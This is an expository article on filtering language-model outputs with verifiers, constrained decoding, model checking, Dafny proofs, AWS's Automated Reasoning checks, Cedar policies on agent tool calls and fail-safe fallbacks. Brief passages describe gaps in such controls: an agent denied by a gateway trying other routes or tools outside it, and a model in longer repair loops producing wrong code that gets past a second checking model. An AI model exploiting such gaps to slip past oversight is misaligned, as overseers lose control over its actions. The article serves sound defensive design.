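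Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials matched the theory. The trials were random draws from the distribution that the theory assumes, and together they took about a tenth of a second. They involved no language model or verifier, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't show whether real repair loops behave this way. The researchers leave tests on real systems to future work.

The four stages are unlikely to be equally hard, and the hardest one largely determines the total number of attempts. If three stages succeed 90% of the time and the fourth 5%, the average total is about 23 attempts, but using the mean success rate as δ in 4/δ gives about 6. Using the lowest rate gives 80, a valid but very loose upper bound on the average.

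δ can also change between attempts. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that a model's performance can drift as the conversation fills its context window, the amount of text it can take into account. The model can also keep making the same mistake. In the travel-planning test by Gundawar and colleagues, GPT-4o's success rate reached only 23.9% with up to ten rounds of criticism. Ten independent tries at its unaided rate of 8.3% would have given about 58% if every task had been equally hard. Some tasks were probably much harder than others, and the feedback did not make up for that.

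The most important assumption is that δ is above zero at every stage. It can be zero for several reasons:

- The specification contradicts itself, so no program meets it.
- The program is correct, but the solver always runs out of time on the proof.
- The program compiles but is wrong. No invariant can then complete the proof, and the model of Dantas and colleagues has no step that goes back to rewrite the code.

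In each case the loop never ends, and the theorem does not apply. A developer watching the loop cannot easily tell whether δ is zero or very small, and published success rates do not show which it is. Dantas and colleagues collected rates between 0.36 and 0.88 from other studies, including 54.3% for GPT-4 repairing security flaws. The 54.3% could mean that GPT-4 has about an even chance on every flaw, or that it always repairs about half of them and never the rest. A repair loop therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fallback for when it reaches the limit.

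### Constraining the model while it writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the system picks one. Constrained decoding rules out any token that would make it impossible for the text to become a valid output. For example, if a model is writing a date and has produced `31-0`, the next digit can only be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 8, because February, April, June and September have no 31st.

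```
given: request x, specification φ

text ← empty
repeat:
    t ← a next token proposed by the model
    if text + t can still lead to an output that meets φ:
        add t to text
    else:
        rule out t at this point and propose another
until the model ends the text or no token is left
if text is complete and meets φ: release it
else: the result is ⊥
```

It is easy to check whether an unfinished output can still become valid when the format is simple, like a date. It is harder for rules about what a program means, because an unfinished program may look wrong but become valid once it is completed. In TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, `1 + myString` might break a rule that requires a number, but continuing it to `1 + myString.length` satisfies the rule.

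Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *ChopChop*, a general tool for enforcing such rules. The user supplies a grammar for the language and "pruners", functions that remove rule-breaking programs from a set of programs. Their example is sums of odd numbers whose total is even. If the model has written `1+2`, ChopChop blocks a plus sign, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It allows another 2, because the text could continue as `1+221`.

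To reach such a decision, ChopChop first works out the possible readings of the text so far, since the 2 might be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one. ChopChop then builds a description of every program that could follow, applies the pruners and tests whether any program remains. There are usually infinitely many possible programs, so the description stays finite by referring back to itself. For example, it can define a sum as either a number or a sum plus a number.

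An exact test of whether a partial program can be completed into a valid one is not always possible. For TypeScript's type rules, ChopChop uses an approximate test that sometimes accepts a partial program with no valid completion but never rejects one that has a valid completion. The system still checks the finished program, so the guarantee depends on that final check rather than the earlier tests.

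Nagy and colleagues tested three small, older code models, each at five levels of randomness. One task was to rewrite ten short formulas as equivalent ones, and another was to write 72 TypeScript functions that compile. The table shows the total number of successful runs across all models and settings.

| Task | Runs | Unconstrained | Grammar only | ChopChop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent rewriting | 150 | 0 | 0 | 118 |
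| Equivalent rewriting, with markers around the code | 150 | 26 | 39 | 124 |
| TypeScript that compiles | 1,080 | 781 | 651 | 932 |

The zeros are partly due to formatting, because the models often added explanations to the code. The grammar alone didn't prevent this, and one model wrote an English sentence that counted as a valid program because the grammar allowed a row of words as a series of function calls. On TypeScript, the grammar alone did worse than no constraint because it covered only part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. An earlier tool that covered more of TypeScript did better than ChopChop, with 1,035 successes. None of these TypeScript figures measure whether the functions did what the task asked.

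Constraints can also take effect too late to help. In one run with only the grammar enforced, a model declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it. ChopChop would block the change but not the earlier declaration, which was legal when the model wrote it. After such a conflict, models tend to write blank lines, comments or ever more deeply nested arithmetic until time runs out.

The tests usually added between 50 and 230 milliseconds per token. CodeLlama-13B took 81 milliseconds per token without them, so it ran at roughly a third to two thirds of its normal speed, though the researchers describe the added time as very small.

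### Learning a model's typical mistakes

Writing exact rules for a language takes expertise. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) builds on the fact that a given model tends to repeat a few mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-7B often called a softmax operator that does not exist in MLIR, a notation used in compilers.

The PALLA method samples outputs from the model, uses a tool such as a compiler to separate valid outputs from invalid ones, and groups the invalid ones by type of error. A stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, writes short Python functions that recognise each type of error from the beginning of an output. PALLA keeps a function if it catches invalid samples and almost never blocks valid ones. It repeats the process twice because blocking some mistakes can lead to others.

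These functions, called prefix filters, don't have to be correct in general. One filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any TypeScript answer that begins with whitespace, because that model almost always produced an empty answer after it. Gemma3-12B often puts a blank line before a valid answer, so the same filter would reject much of its valid output.

In one TypeScript test, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 16.0% to 70.0%. With ten tries per task, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 29 of 50 tasks with the filters and 16 without them, so the outputs were not just trivial programs that compile. Gemma3-12B gained nothing, because 95% of its outputs already compiled, leaving too few mistakes to learn from.

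The filters increased the number of tokens per output by an average of 26.5% for conversation summaries and 60.5% for MLIR, but by 914.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TypeScript. At a 16% pass rate, sampling whole programs and compiling each one takes about six tries per success on average, so resampling may take less computation than generating ten times as many tokens. Prefix filters are more useful when the real checker is slow or unavailable while the model is writing. They do not replace the checker, since 30% of the outputs in the TypeScript test still failed to compile.

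### How masking changes the choice of output

Masking, which rules out tokens one at a time, can make unlikely outputs common. Suppose the model starts with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. It then produces a valid ending 1% of the time after A and every time after B.

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones. The chance of drawing a valid output that starts with A is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the chance of drawing one that starts with B is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So about 8% of the valid outputs (0.009/0.109) start with A.

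Masking allows both A and B, because each has at least one valid ending. The model starts with A 90% of the time, and masking then blocks every token that leads to an invalid ending. Those outputs therefore have endings that the model would rarely have produced without masking.

All of these outputs meet the specification, so the guarantee holds with either method. Masking also takes less computation here, since rejection sampling needs about nine tries per valid output. But if the specification is too loose, the choice of method can matter a great deal. For example, if the valid outputs that start with A are wrong and those that start with B are right, rejection sampling returns a wrong output 8% of the time and masking does so 90% of the time.

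To match rejection sampling, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that a valid ending follows, which is usually unknown. ChopChop instead uses the masking described above, removing a rejected token and picking another in the same place. Nagy and colleagues note that constrained decoding distorts the model's distribution and treat correcting the distortion as a separate problem.

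Kim and colleagues' system instead abandons the whole attempt when a filter catches a mistake. It records the tokens up to that point as a forbidden beginning, adjusts the probabilities of the earlier tokens to match, and starts again. In the example, A becomes less likely with each failed ending the system records. The outputs that pass the filter keep the relative probabilities the model gave them, but the abandoned attempts mean the model has to generate more tokens.

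### Retries against a specification that is too loose

So far, p has been the chance of passing. If the specification is too loose, some passing outputs are wrong. Let r be the chance per try of a right output that passes, and e the chance of a wrong output that passes. If the system releases the first survivor, the share of wrong outputs among those released is e/(e + r). The chance of releasing a wrong output within N tries is:

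e/(e + r) × [1 − (1 − e − r)^N]

With r = 0.005 and e = 0.01, two thirds of the released outputs are wrong. More tries don't change that share, but they turn empty results into released outputs:

| Tries | Right output | Wrong output | Empty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.4% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 26.0% | 52.0% | 22.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.0% |

The check in this example could be quite strict. If only one candidate in 200 is right and all the right ones pass, a check that stops 99% of the wrong ones gives an e of about 0.01, but the wrong candidates that pass still outnumber the right ones by about two to one. The same arithmetic applies if the specification is fine but the checker is unsound.

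For a single task, the chance that the first output to pass is wrong doesn't depend on how many outputs failed before it, but across a mixture of tasks, that chance rises with the number of failures. Let r be the chance that an output is correct and passes, and e the chance that it is wrong and passes. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with r = 0.5, and half are hard, with r = 0.005, while e is 0.01 for both. About 4% of the outputs that pass on the first try are wrong. Among outputs that pass on the eleventh try after ten failures, about 65% are wrong, because nearly all the easy tasks have already produced a passing output by then.

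Stroebl and colleagues observed this in 2024 with programs that had to pass a small set of tests. They used a much larger set to check which programs were correct, and found that the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. When they counted the harm from a wrong program as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they report, even if computing cost nothing.

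In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew up to eight answers per maths problem from Qwen3-8B, using a checker that compared only the final answer with the reference. They sorted passing solutions into three groups by how many attempts it had taken to get both a pass and a fail on the problem. Three mathematicians with doctorates then judged 100 solutions from each group, without knowing which group a solution came from. They judged 28% to be wrong in the two-attempt group, 35% in the group that took three or four attempts, and 49% in the group that took five to eight. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that.

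Many of these solutions reached the right number by faulty reasoning, so the check was adequate for a user who needs only the number but too loose for one who wants a valid derivation. Estimates from two model judges showed the same upward trend but lower rates, at most 24.4%, so relying on a model would have understated the problem.

When a stronger model generates the candidates, a smaller share of those that pass are wrong, although its mistakes can be harder to catch. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Iyengar found that 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the passing programs were wrong when the model was weaker. Both findings can be true because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose GPT-4o is right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B 5%, and that all right programs pass.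 Then about 3% of GPT-4o's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 22% of Vicuna-7B's.

Imperfect checkers also reject correct outputs. An agent given one attempt per issue on SWE-bench Verified solved 32.5% of them. When a model judge filtered its patches, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again.

A retry can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose a share π of the rejected answers are wrong, and a retry corrects a share R of those but makes wrong a share D of the rejected answers that were right. Retrying then helps only if πR is greater than (1 − π)D. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing every flagged answer gained 8 correct answers out of 1,319 questions. The best method, which used further tests to choose between the old answer and the new one, raised accuracy from 27.82% to 28.96%, a difference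 that was not statistically significant.

Asking several judges instead of one doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar compared a single verdict with the majority of nine verdicts drawn from a pool of eight model judges. On a set of maths problems, the majority accepted more right answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%). A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes often repeated the same mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' mistakes were less alike, and with 64 candidates per question the majority vote raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points.

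## How a checker reaches its verdict

The filters so far have relied on test suites, regular expressions, compilers and solvers. These checkers work differently, so a pass from one can mean much more than a pass from another.

| Checker | What goes in | What it computes | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runner | A program, and inputs with expected outputs | The program's output on each input | The program is right on those inputs |
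| Regular-expression matcher | A string and a pattern | Whether the string fits the pattern | The string belongs to the pattern's language |
| Model checker | A model of a system's behaviour and a temporal-logic formula | Whether any path through the model violates the formula | Every behaviour in the model satisfies the formula |
| Deductive verifier | A program with a precondition and a postcondition | Whether the postcondition follows, usually with an SMT solver's help | The program is right on every input that meets the precondition |
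| Proof assistant's kernel | A statement and a proof | Whether each step of the proof follows the rules | The statement follows from the axioms |

Tests are easy to set up, and they work on any program that runs. But they can miss a fault, as the sample strings for date patterns can.

A regular-expression matcher gives an exact answer. In the textbook method, it turns the pattern into a finite automaton, which is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. It reads the string one character at a time, following these rules, and accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. To compare two patterns, a program runs their automata side by side and looks for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other does not. The number of pairs is finite, so the search always ends. It either finds a string that only one pattern accepts, such as 31-02-2026, or proves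 that both accept the same strings.

### Checking a robot's plan

Model checking applies a similar search to behaviour over time. Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, used it on robot plans written by GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. One task was to turn right at a 90-degree intersection. The plan is a short program that can call three functions. One reports whether a pedestrian is in view, one publishes a velocity (sends a speed command to the robot), and one stops the robot. The specification is:

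G(pedestrian → X ¬publish velocity)

In LTL, G means "always", X means "in the next state" and ¬ means "not". Whenever a pedestrian is in view, the robot must not publish a velocity in the next step.

The model proposed two plans, and the first had a fault. Reduced to its essentials, a plan with that fault looks like this:

```
if pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
publish velocity
```

A plan without it keeps looking until the way is clear:

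```
while pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
publish velocity
```

The checker works in four steps:

1. A parser breaks the plan into a syntax tree, which records how its statements nest.
2. Fixed rules turn each condition, loop and function call in the tree into states and transitions of an automaton.
3. The system combines this automaton with a model of the surroundings. Here the surroundings have two states, pedestrian and no pedestrian, and can switch between them at any moment.
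4. A model checker searches the combined automaton for a path that violates the formula.

For the faulty plan it finds one:

| Step | Plan | Pedestrian in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks for pedestrians | yes |
| 2 | stops | yes, another has arrived |
| 3 | publishes a velocity | makes no difference |

The first plan fails because the pedestrian in step 2 makes the velocity command in step 3 a violation. The second plan passes because the robot can reach its velocity command only directly after a check that finds nobody. A road test would expose the first plan's flaw only if a second pedestrian appeared at the right moment.

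In another task, a robot had to fetch a backpack and could ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were in the room. The model checker found a path where someone takes the backpack and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person without checking that the backpack is still there.

A pass applies only to the model of the robot and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, note that their similar, earlier method assumes every action succeeds. The proof doesn't cover a robot that skids after `stop()` or a camera that misses a pedestrian.

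The builder also chooses which states to include in the model of the surroundings. A traffic light has three lamps, which gives eight combinations of on and off, but a working light may use only three of them. Leaving out the other five makes the check faster and avoids false alarms. But if the builder leaves out a state that can occur, the checker may pass an unsafe plan. Including every combination is the cautious choice, but the number of states doubles with each yes-or-no sensor reading, so twenty readings give more than a million.

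Yang and Ward's team also proved that a sequence of plans that each pass the check is safe, as long as the step from each plan to the next breaks no rule. Without that condition, one plan could end with a pedestrian in view and the next could begin by publishing a velocity.

### Proving that a method returns the maximum

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The precondition follows the word `requires` and the postcondition follows `ensures`. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) includes a verified function that returns the largest element of a list, written for Verus, a similar verifier for the language Rust. In Dafny it looks like this:

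```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |a| && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|a|` is the length of the list, `a[k]` is the element at position k, counting from 0, and `==>` means "implies". The precondition excludes the empty list, which has no maximum. The first `ensures` line requires every element to be at most m, and the second requires m to be in the list. With the first line alone, a method that returned a number larger than every element would pass.

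In a filter, the developer fixes the `requires` and `ensures` lines, and the model proposes the rest, including the loop invariants. The list can have any length, so the verifier cannot go through the loop pass by pass. It uses the invariants to reason about all the passes at once, and it has to prove five things, known as obligations:

1. Every position the method reads exists. `a[0]` does because the list is not empty, and `a[i]` does because the loop runs only while i is less than the length.
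2. The invariants hold when the loop starts. At that point i is 1 and m is `a[0]`, the only element read so far.
3. Each pass preserves them. If `a[i]` is larger than m, it becomes the new m and is larger than everything before it. If not, m stays the same and is still at least as large as everything read.
4. When the loop ends, the invariants imply the postcondition.
5. The loop does end, because the number of unread elements falls by one on each pass.

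The verifier turns these into questions for an SMT solver. For the first half of obligation 4, it asks whether the following can all be true together:

- i ≤ |a| (from the invariant)
- i ≥ |a| (because the loop has ended)
- a[k] ≤ m for every k from 0 up to but not including i
- a[k] > m for some k from 0 up to but not including |a|

The first two lines make i equal to |a|, and the last two then contradict each other. The solver returns "unsat", so no list of any length is a counterexample.

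Suppose a candidate starts with m at 0 and compares it with every element. It returns the right answer for any list that contains a nonnegative number, so it would pass tests on such lists. For the list −3, −1 it returns 0, which is not in the list. No choice of invariants can prove the second `ensures` line for this candidate, so a sound verifier never accepts it.

A proof assistant's kernel checks proofs but does not search for them, so it can be a much smaller program than a solver, with fewer places for mistakes. But a person, a model or another program has to supply every step of the proof. Even a valid proof can establish too little if the statement it proves is weak.

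### The unknown verdict

In a run from *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model wrote a Dafny method to test whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. Dafny reported that it could not prove the postcondition, which is an unknown verdict rather than a fail. The model worked through its invariants, concluded that they implied the postcondition, and added an assertion, which gives the verifier an intermediate fact to prove first.

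According to *DafnyPro* (2026), a likely cause is that Dafny may not infer that the part of an array a loop has read is the whole array once the loop has finished. Correct code then fails verification until the assertion states this explicitly. Before then, two thirds of the obligations in the run had been proved, which gave the model a score of 0.67, but a filter cannot release the code until all of them are proved.

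Better software can reduce the number of unknown verdicts but cannot eliminate them. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A sound and complete checker that always gave an answer could decide this, since "the program stops" is a possible specification. So for ordinary programming languages, every sound checker fails to pass some correct programs.

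Time limits lead to more "unknown" verdicts. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) gives each of three SMT solvers five seconds per query, and counts an unsuccessful search for a finite model as undecided. The solver, its version and the computer all affect whether a proof is found in five seconds, so a candidate that gets "unknown" on one machine may pass on another.

A filter should treat an unknown verdict as a fail, because otherwise the easiest way past the checker would be to write something too complicated to check. This lowers the pass rate p. A repair loop should still distinguish the two verdicts. After a fail, the model needs to change what the program does, while after an unknown, an extra assertion or a simpler version of the same program may be enough.

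### Checking free text: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Unlike a robot plan or a Dafny method, a chatbot's answer is not in a formal language, so a system has to translate it into logic before a solver can check it. Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first released in November 2025.

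A customer first uploads a document such as a staff handbook. A language model goes through it section by section and writes variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for solvers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

Under the rule, a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has a plain-English description, which later translations depend on. AWS advises customers to spell out, for example, that two years of service means 24 months.

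The customer can read the rules in structured English, run test questions and correct mistakes. In one trial with an airline's refund policy, the model extracted the general rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel, but missed its exceptions. The rule then conflicted with another that gives refunds to passengers denied boarding.

When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises and a claim. If a full-time employee with 18 months of tenure asks whether they qualify for parental leave and the chatbot answers yes, the premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then tests whether the policy's rules and the premises can all be true while the claim is false. In this example they cannot, so the claim follows from the rules and premises.

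The translation could be wrong, so in An and colleagues' tests three language models each translated the answer. The solver compares the translations by meaning. Each reading's confidence score is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting its premises. If two models translate an answer as "may enter the park" and the third as "may not", the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three translations have to agree.

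The service returns seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | In a strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M and P imply C | pass |
| Invalid | M and P imply that C is false | fail |
| Satisfiable | C is possible but does not follow | fail |
| Impossible | P contradicts M | unknown |
| Translation ambiguous | confidence is below the threshold | unknown |
| Too complex | the text or the logic exceeds the limits | unknown |
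| No translations | the policy has no variables for the text | unknown |

The service tests for "impossible" before "valid" because every claim follows from a contradiction, so the solver would otherwise find any answer valid.

An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park's admission policy. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. Without credits, the senior price is $35.75 with tax, so the answer is correct. But the park also sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission, and a senior who buys 15 pays $35.34 in total, even though credits reduce the senior discount. The service returns both cases, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid.

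A "valid" verdict covers only what the models translated. In an AWS example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the checker may return "valid" and list the note among the untranslated parts.

Agreement between translations is evidence that they are right, but three models can make the same mistake. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) instead has a model translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the possible readings of a sentence from a grammar of English and certifies a model's formula if it is equivalent to one of them. Its soundness depends on every derived reading being acceptable, and a certified formula can still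 express a reading that the writer did not mean.

*Position* (2026) argues that a system that translates text into a formula and passes it to Lean or Z3 keeps its guarantee, because the final checker is still sound. That guarantee covers the formula, but it extends to the original text only if the translation is correct. Amazon's own tests measured how often the translation goes wrong.

### What the advertised 99% measures

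AWS launched the service in August 2025 with a post entitled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). A later announcement, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), advertises up to 99% accuracy "in detecting correct responses". Neither defines the figure. An and colleagues do define a figure above 99%, which they call soundness:

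1 − (wrong answers that got "valid" ÷ all answers checked)

They tested 563 answers about policy documents three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Answer was valid | Answer was not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "valid" | 169 | 10 |
| Any other verdict | 962 | 548 |

Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong passes, or 0.6%, so the score is 99.4%. The 0.6% is an error rate measured on one set of examples and does not establish soundness in the sense used earlier.

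According to the same table, 94.4% of the "valid" verdicts were right, so about one in 18 was wrong. The service recognised only 14.9% of the valid answers. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on Amazon's measure. If the 2026 announcement refers to this result, its wording is misleading, because a reader would expect the service to recognise 99 out of 100 correct responses, and it recognised about 15.

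An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can score higher on their measure by withholding approval, and they report the other figures alongside it. They chose this measure because companies that run chatbots want to know how likely a request is to end in a wrong approval. But that likelihood also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If only 1% of its answers were wrong, a checker that approved everything would score 99%.

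With a single translation, the service passed 27 wrong answers, compared with 10 when it compared translations, but it recognised 28.0% of the valid ones. Three model judges that all had to agree performed similarly, passing 30 wrong answers and recognising 32.4% of the valid ones.

This test used the language model's policies without human corrections. In the airline trial, several hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers the checker recognised from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced the number of wrong answers it passed from two to none. But only 18 of the 62 test answers were wrong, so a checker that passed 15% of wrong answers would still have had about a 5% chance of passing none of them.

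### From the verdict to the released answer

In the basic scheme, the system releases the candidate that passed the checker, unchanged. Some systems then have a language model explain the result to the user, and nothing checks the explanation. For example, the model could generate a false statement that the Dafny method above also handles empty lists, even though the method's proof is valid.

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) analyses this process for yes-or-no questions. A language model turns the question into a formula, a solver returns a verdict v, and a language model puts the verdict into words. A rule ρ defines which answer each verdict implies. If the formula negates the property in question, ρ maps "unsat" to "yes" and "sat" to "no". The answer ρ(v) is correct as long as the formula and ρ represent the question correctly and the solver is right.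 A certificate from the solver can confirm v, but it does not cover the model's final sentence.

Could another program catch wrong sentences? Huang and Deng compare three ways of doing so:

- Compare the conclusion in the text with ρ(v). This catches every wrong conclusion and raises no false alarms.
- Compare the verdict quoted in the text with v. This misses a text that quotes "unsat" correctly and then draws the wrong conclusion.
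- Test whether the quoted verdict and the conclusion agree with each other. This misses a text that gets both wrong.

Only the first method is reliable, and it has to compute ρ(v). The system could simply release ρ(v) itself, which is correct whatever the model writes. In practice, a fixed template such as "The policy does not allow this refund" can replace the model's sentence. The same applies to other solvers and to proof assistants, whose kernels certify a theorem but not a description of it. When the verdict does not determine the answer, as with advice on what to do next, nothing can replace the model's text in this way, and it remains unchecked.

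### What has to be trusted

Although nobody has to trust the model, several other parts of a filter still have to work:

- The checker, including any solver or kernel it calls, and the computer it runs on.
- The translator. For the robot this is a set of fixed rules, and for Amazon's service it is several language models. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) translates ordinary programs into the language of an existing verifier. It calls the result "formal program reasoning" rather than end-to-end verification, because nobody has formally established that every translation, the description of the environment and the account of the source language are right.
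- The runtime, meaning whatever executes the candidate after release. The date pattern has to run in the tool that the specification names, and the robot's `stop()` has to stop the robot.
- The release path, the code between the verdict and the user. It has to release exactly the candidate that passed, and only after a pass.

AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* explains that Amazon's service only reports its findings, so the customer's own application has to withhold any answer that fails the check. With some ways of calling the service, a request that lacks the right tags succeeds without an error but is never checked, and the only sign is a counter set to 0 in the response.

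The same guide recommends that applications deliver off-topic answers without validation or leave them to other filters. Its sample code also ranks "no translations" as less severe than "valid", so an answer with one proved claim and one untranslated claim counts as valid overall. An application that has to fail safe needs stricter code that releases an answer only if the check ran, every finding was "valid" and the whole answer was translated.

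## What the system does when no candidate passes

When no candidate passes, the basic scheme returns ⊥ and runs the fallback. The fallback is usually meant to make the system fail safe, which means that a failure leaves it in a state its builders have already judged acceptable. For example, a railway signal fails safe if it turns red when its wiring breaks, because stopping the trains prevents collisions, although it also delays them.

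A system can fail safe without continuing to operate. For example, a chatbot can refuse to answer when its checker breaks down. If it sends out its unchecked first draft instead, it keeps working but does not fail safe. An airliner cannot stop in midair, so if its main flight computer fails, another one has to keep flying the plane, which engineers call fail-operational design.

### Fail-safe defaults

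Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for computers that several people share. They credit it to E. Glaser in 1965. The system denies all access by default and grants it only when the rules allow, rather than granting access to everything the rules don't exclude.

The argument for refusing access by default is that people soon notice mistakes that cause refusals. In a large system, the people writing the rules will overlook some files. If the default is to refuse, the first person who needs an overlooked file can't open it and complains. If the default is to allow, the file stays open, and people may never notice the mistake in ordinary use.

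A filter that releases an output only after it passes the check fails safe, because it releases nothing if the checker crashes or runs out of time. A filter that blocks only known kinds of bad output will let through any kind its builders did not think of.

Saltzer and Schroeder also required a system to check every access to every object. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change after the check. Similarly, if the specification has changed since a stored candidate passed, the system should check the candidate again before releasing it.

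### Default deny for agents' tool calls

An AI agent does more than write text. It calls tools, which are programs that issue refunds, look up customers or change files. Each call is a candidate, and a filter can check it before the tool runs. Amazon sells such a filter as part of AgentCore, its service for running agents, and made it generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools compares each call with policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. Once a customer attaches a set of policies, the gateway decides as follows:

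1. If any "forbid" policy matches the call, deny it.
2. If no "forbid" policy matches and at least one "permit" policy does, allow it.
3. If no policy matches, deny it.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only the user John can issue refunds, and only of "$500 or less". But the policy's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so the gateway would deny a refund of exactly $500. John would discover this error the first time he tried to issue one. If someone had typed 5000 instead, the policy would have allowed refunds well over $500, and John would have had no reason to report the error.

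The source of the facts in a policy also matters. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a discount that depends on the customer's tier and the size of the order. The tier comes from the customer's login token, which the model cannot alter, but the order size comes from the model's own call. A policy can cap a number the model supplies but cannot verify it. If a policy allowed refunds for damaged goods and the model filled in the "damaged" field, the check would add very little.

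The gateway also hides tools that the current policies would always deny, so the model doesn't waste attempts on them. After a denial, the agent keeps running and may try another way to reach its goal. This is harmless as long as every such attempt goes through the gateway, but the gateway can't control tools the agent can reach directly.

### Refusing, revising and asking a person

Denying a single call may be enough for an agent that can try something else. When there is nothing else to try, the system needs a fallback for the whole request. There are four common ones:

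| Fallback | What it needs | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and give the reason | A situation in which no output does no harm | The user needs something immediately |
| Return the request for revision | A request or specification that someone can improve | The request was fine and the model was too weak |
| Ask a person | Someone with the time and knowledge to decide | Questions are frequent or urgent |
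| Run a verified backup | A simpler method that its builders have shown to be safe | No simple method can do the job |

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026), a tool for exploring legal and other arguments, uses the first three. One of its language model's two tasks is to answer questions about a case from a set of documents. A program checks that every citation refers to one of the documents and that every quotation appears in the passages given to the model. If a draft fails, the model tries once more. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

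The second task is to turn a user's plain-English sentence into a formal rule. The model gets three attempts. If all three fail, the tool abandons the request and reports what was wrong so the user can rephrase it. If an attempt passes, the user still has to confirm the rule before it takes effect. When the tool refuses, the user loses only one answer or one new rule. The rest of the tool still works, because an ordinary program, not the model, computes which conclusions follow from the rules.

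A low limit on retries has another advantage when the checker is unsound. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that designs controllers for vehicles and robots. The user describes the obstacles and the target in words, and GPT-4o translates the description into code. A program, Dionysos, then computes a controller that is guaranteed to reach the target and avoid every obstacle in the code. The guarantee is no use if the translation puts an obstacle in the wrong place, so a second GPT-4o agent compares the code with the description before Dionysos runs.

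If the second agent finds a mistake, it sends feedback to the first, for at most k_max = 2 rounds. If the code is still wrong, the system halts and passes the feedback to the user. Bayat and colleagues chose such a low limit because, in longer loops, the first agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to get past the second.

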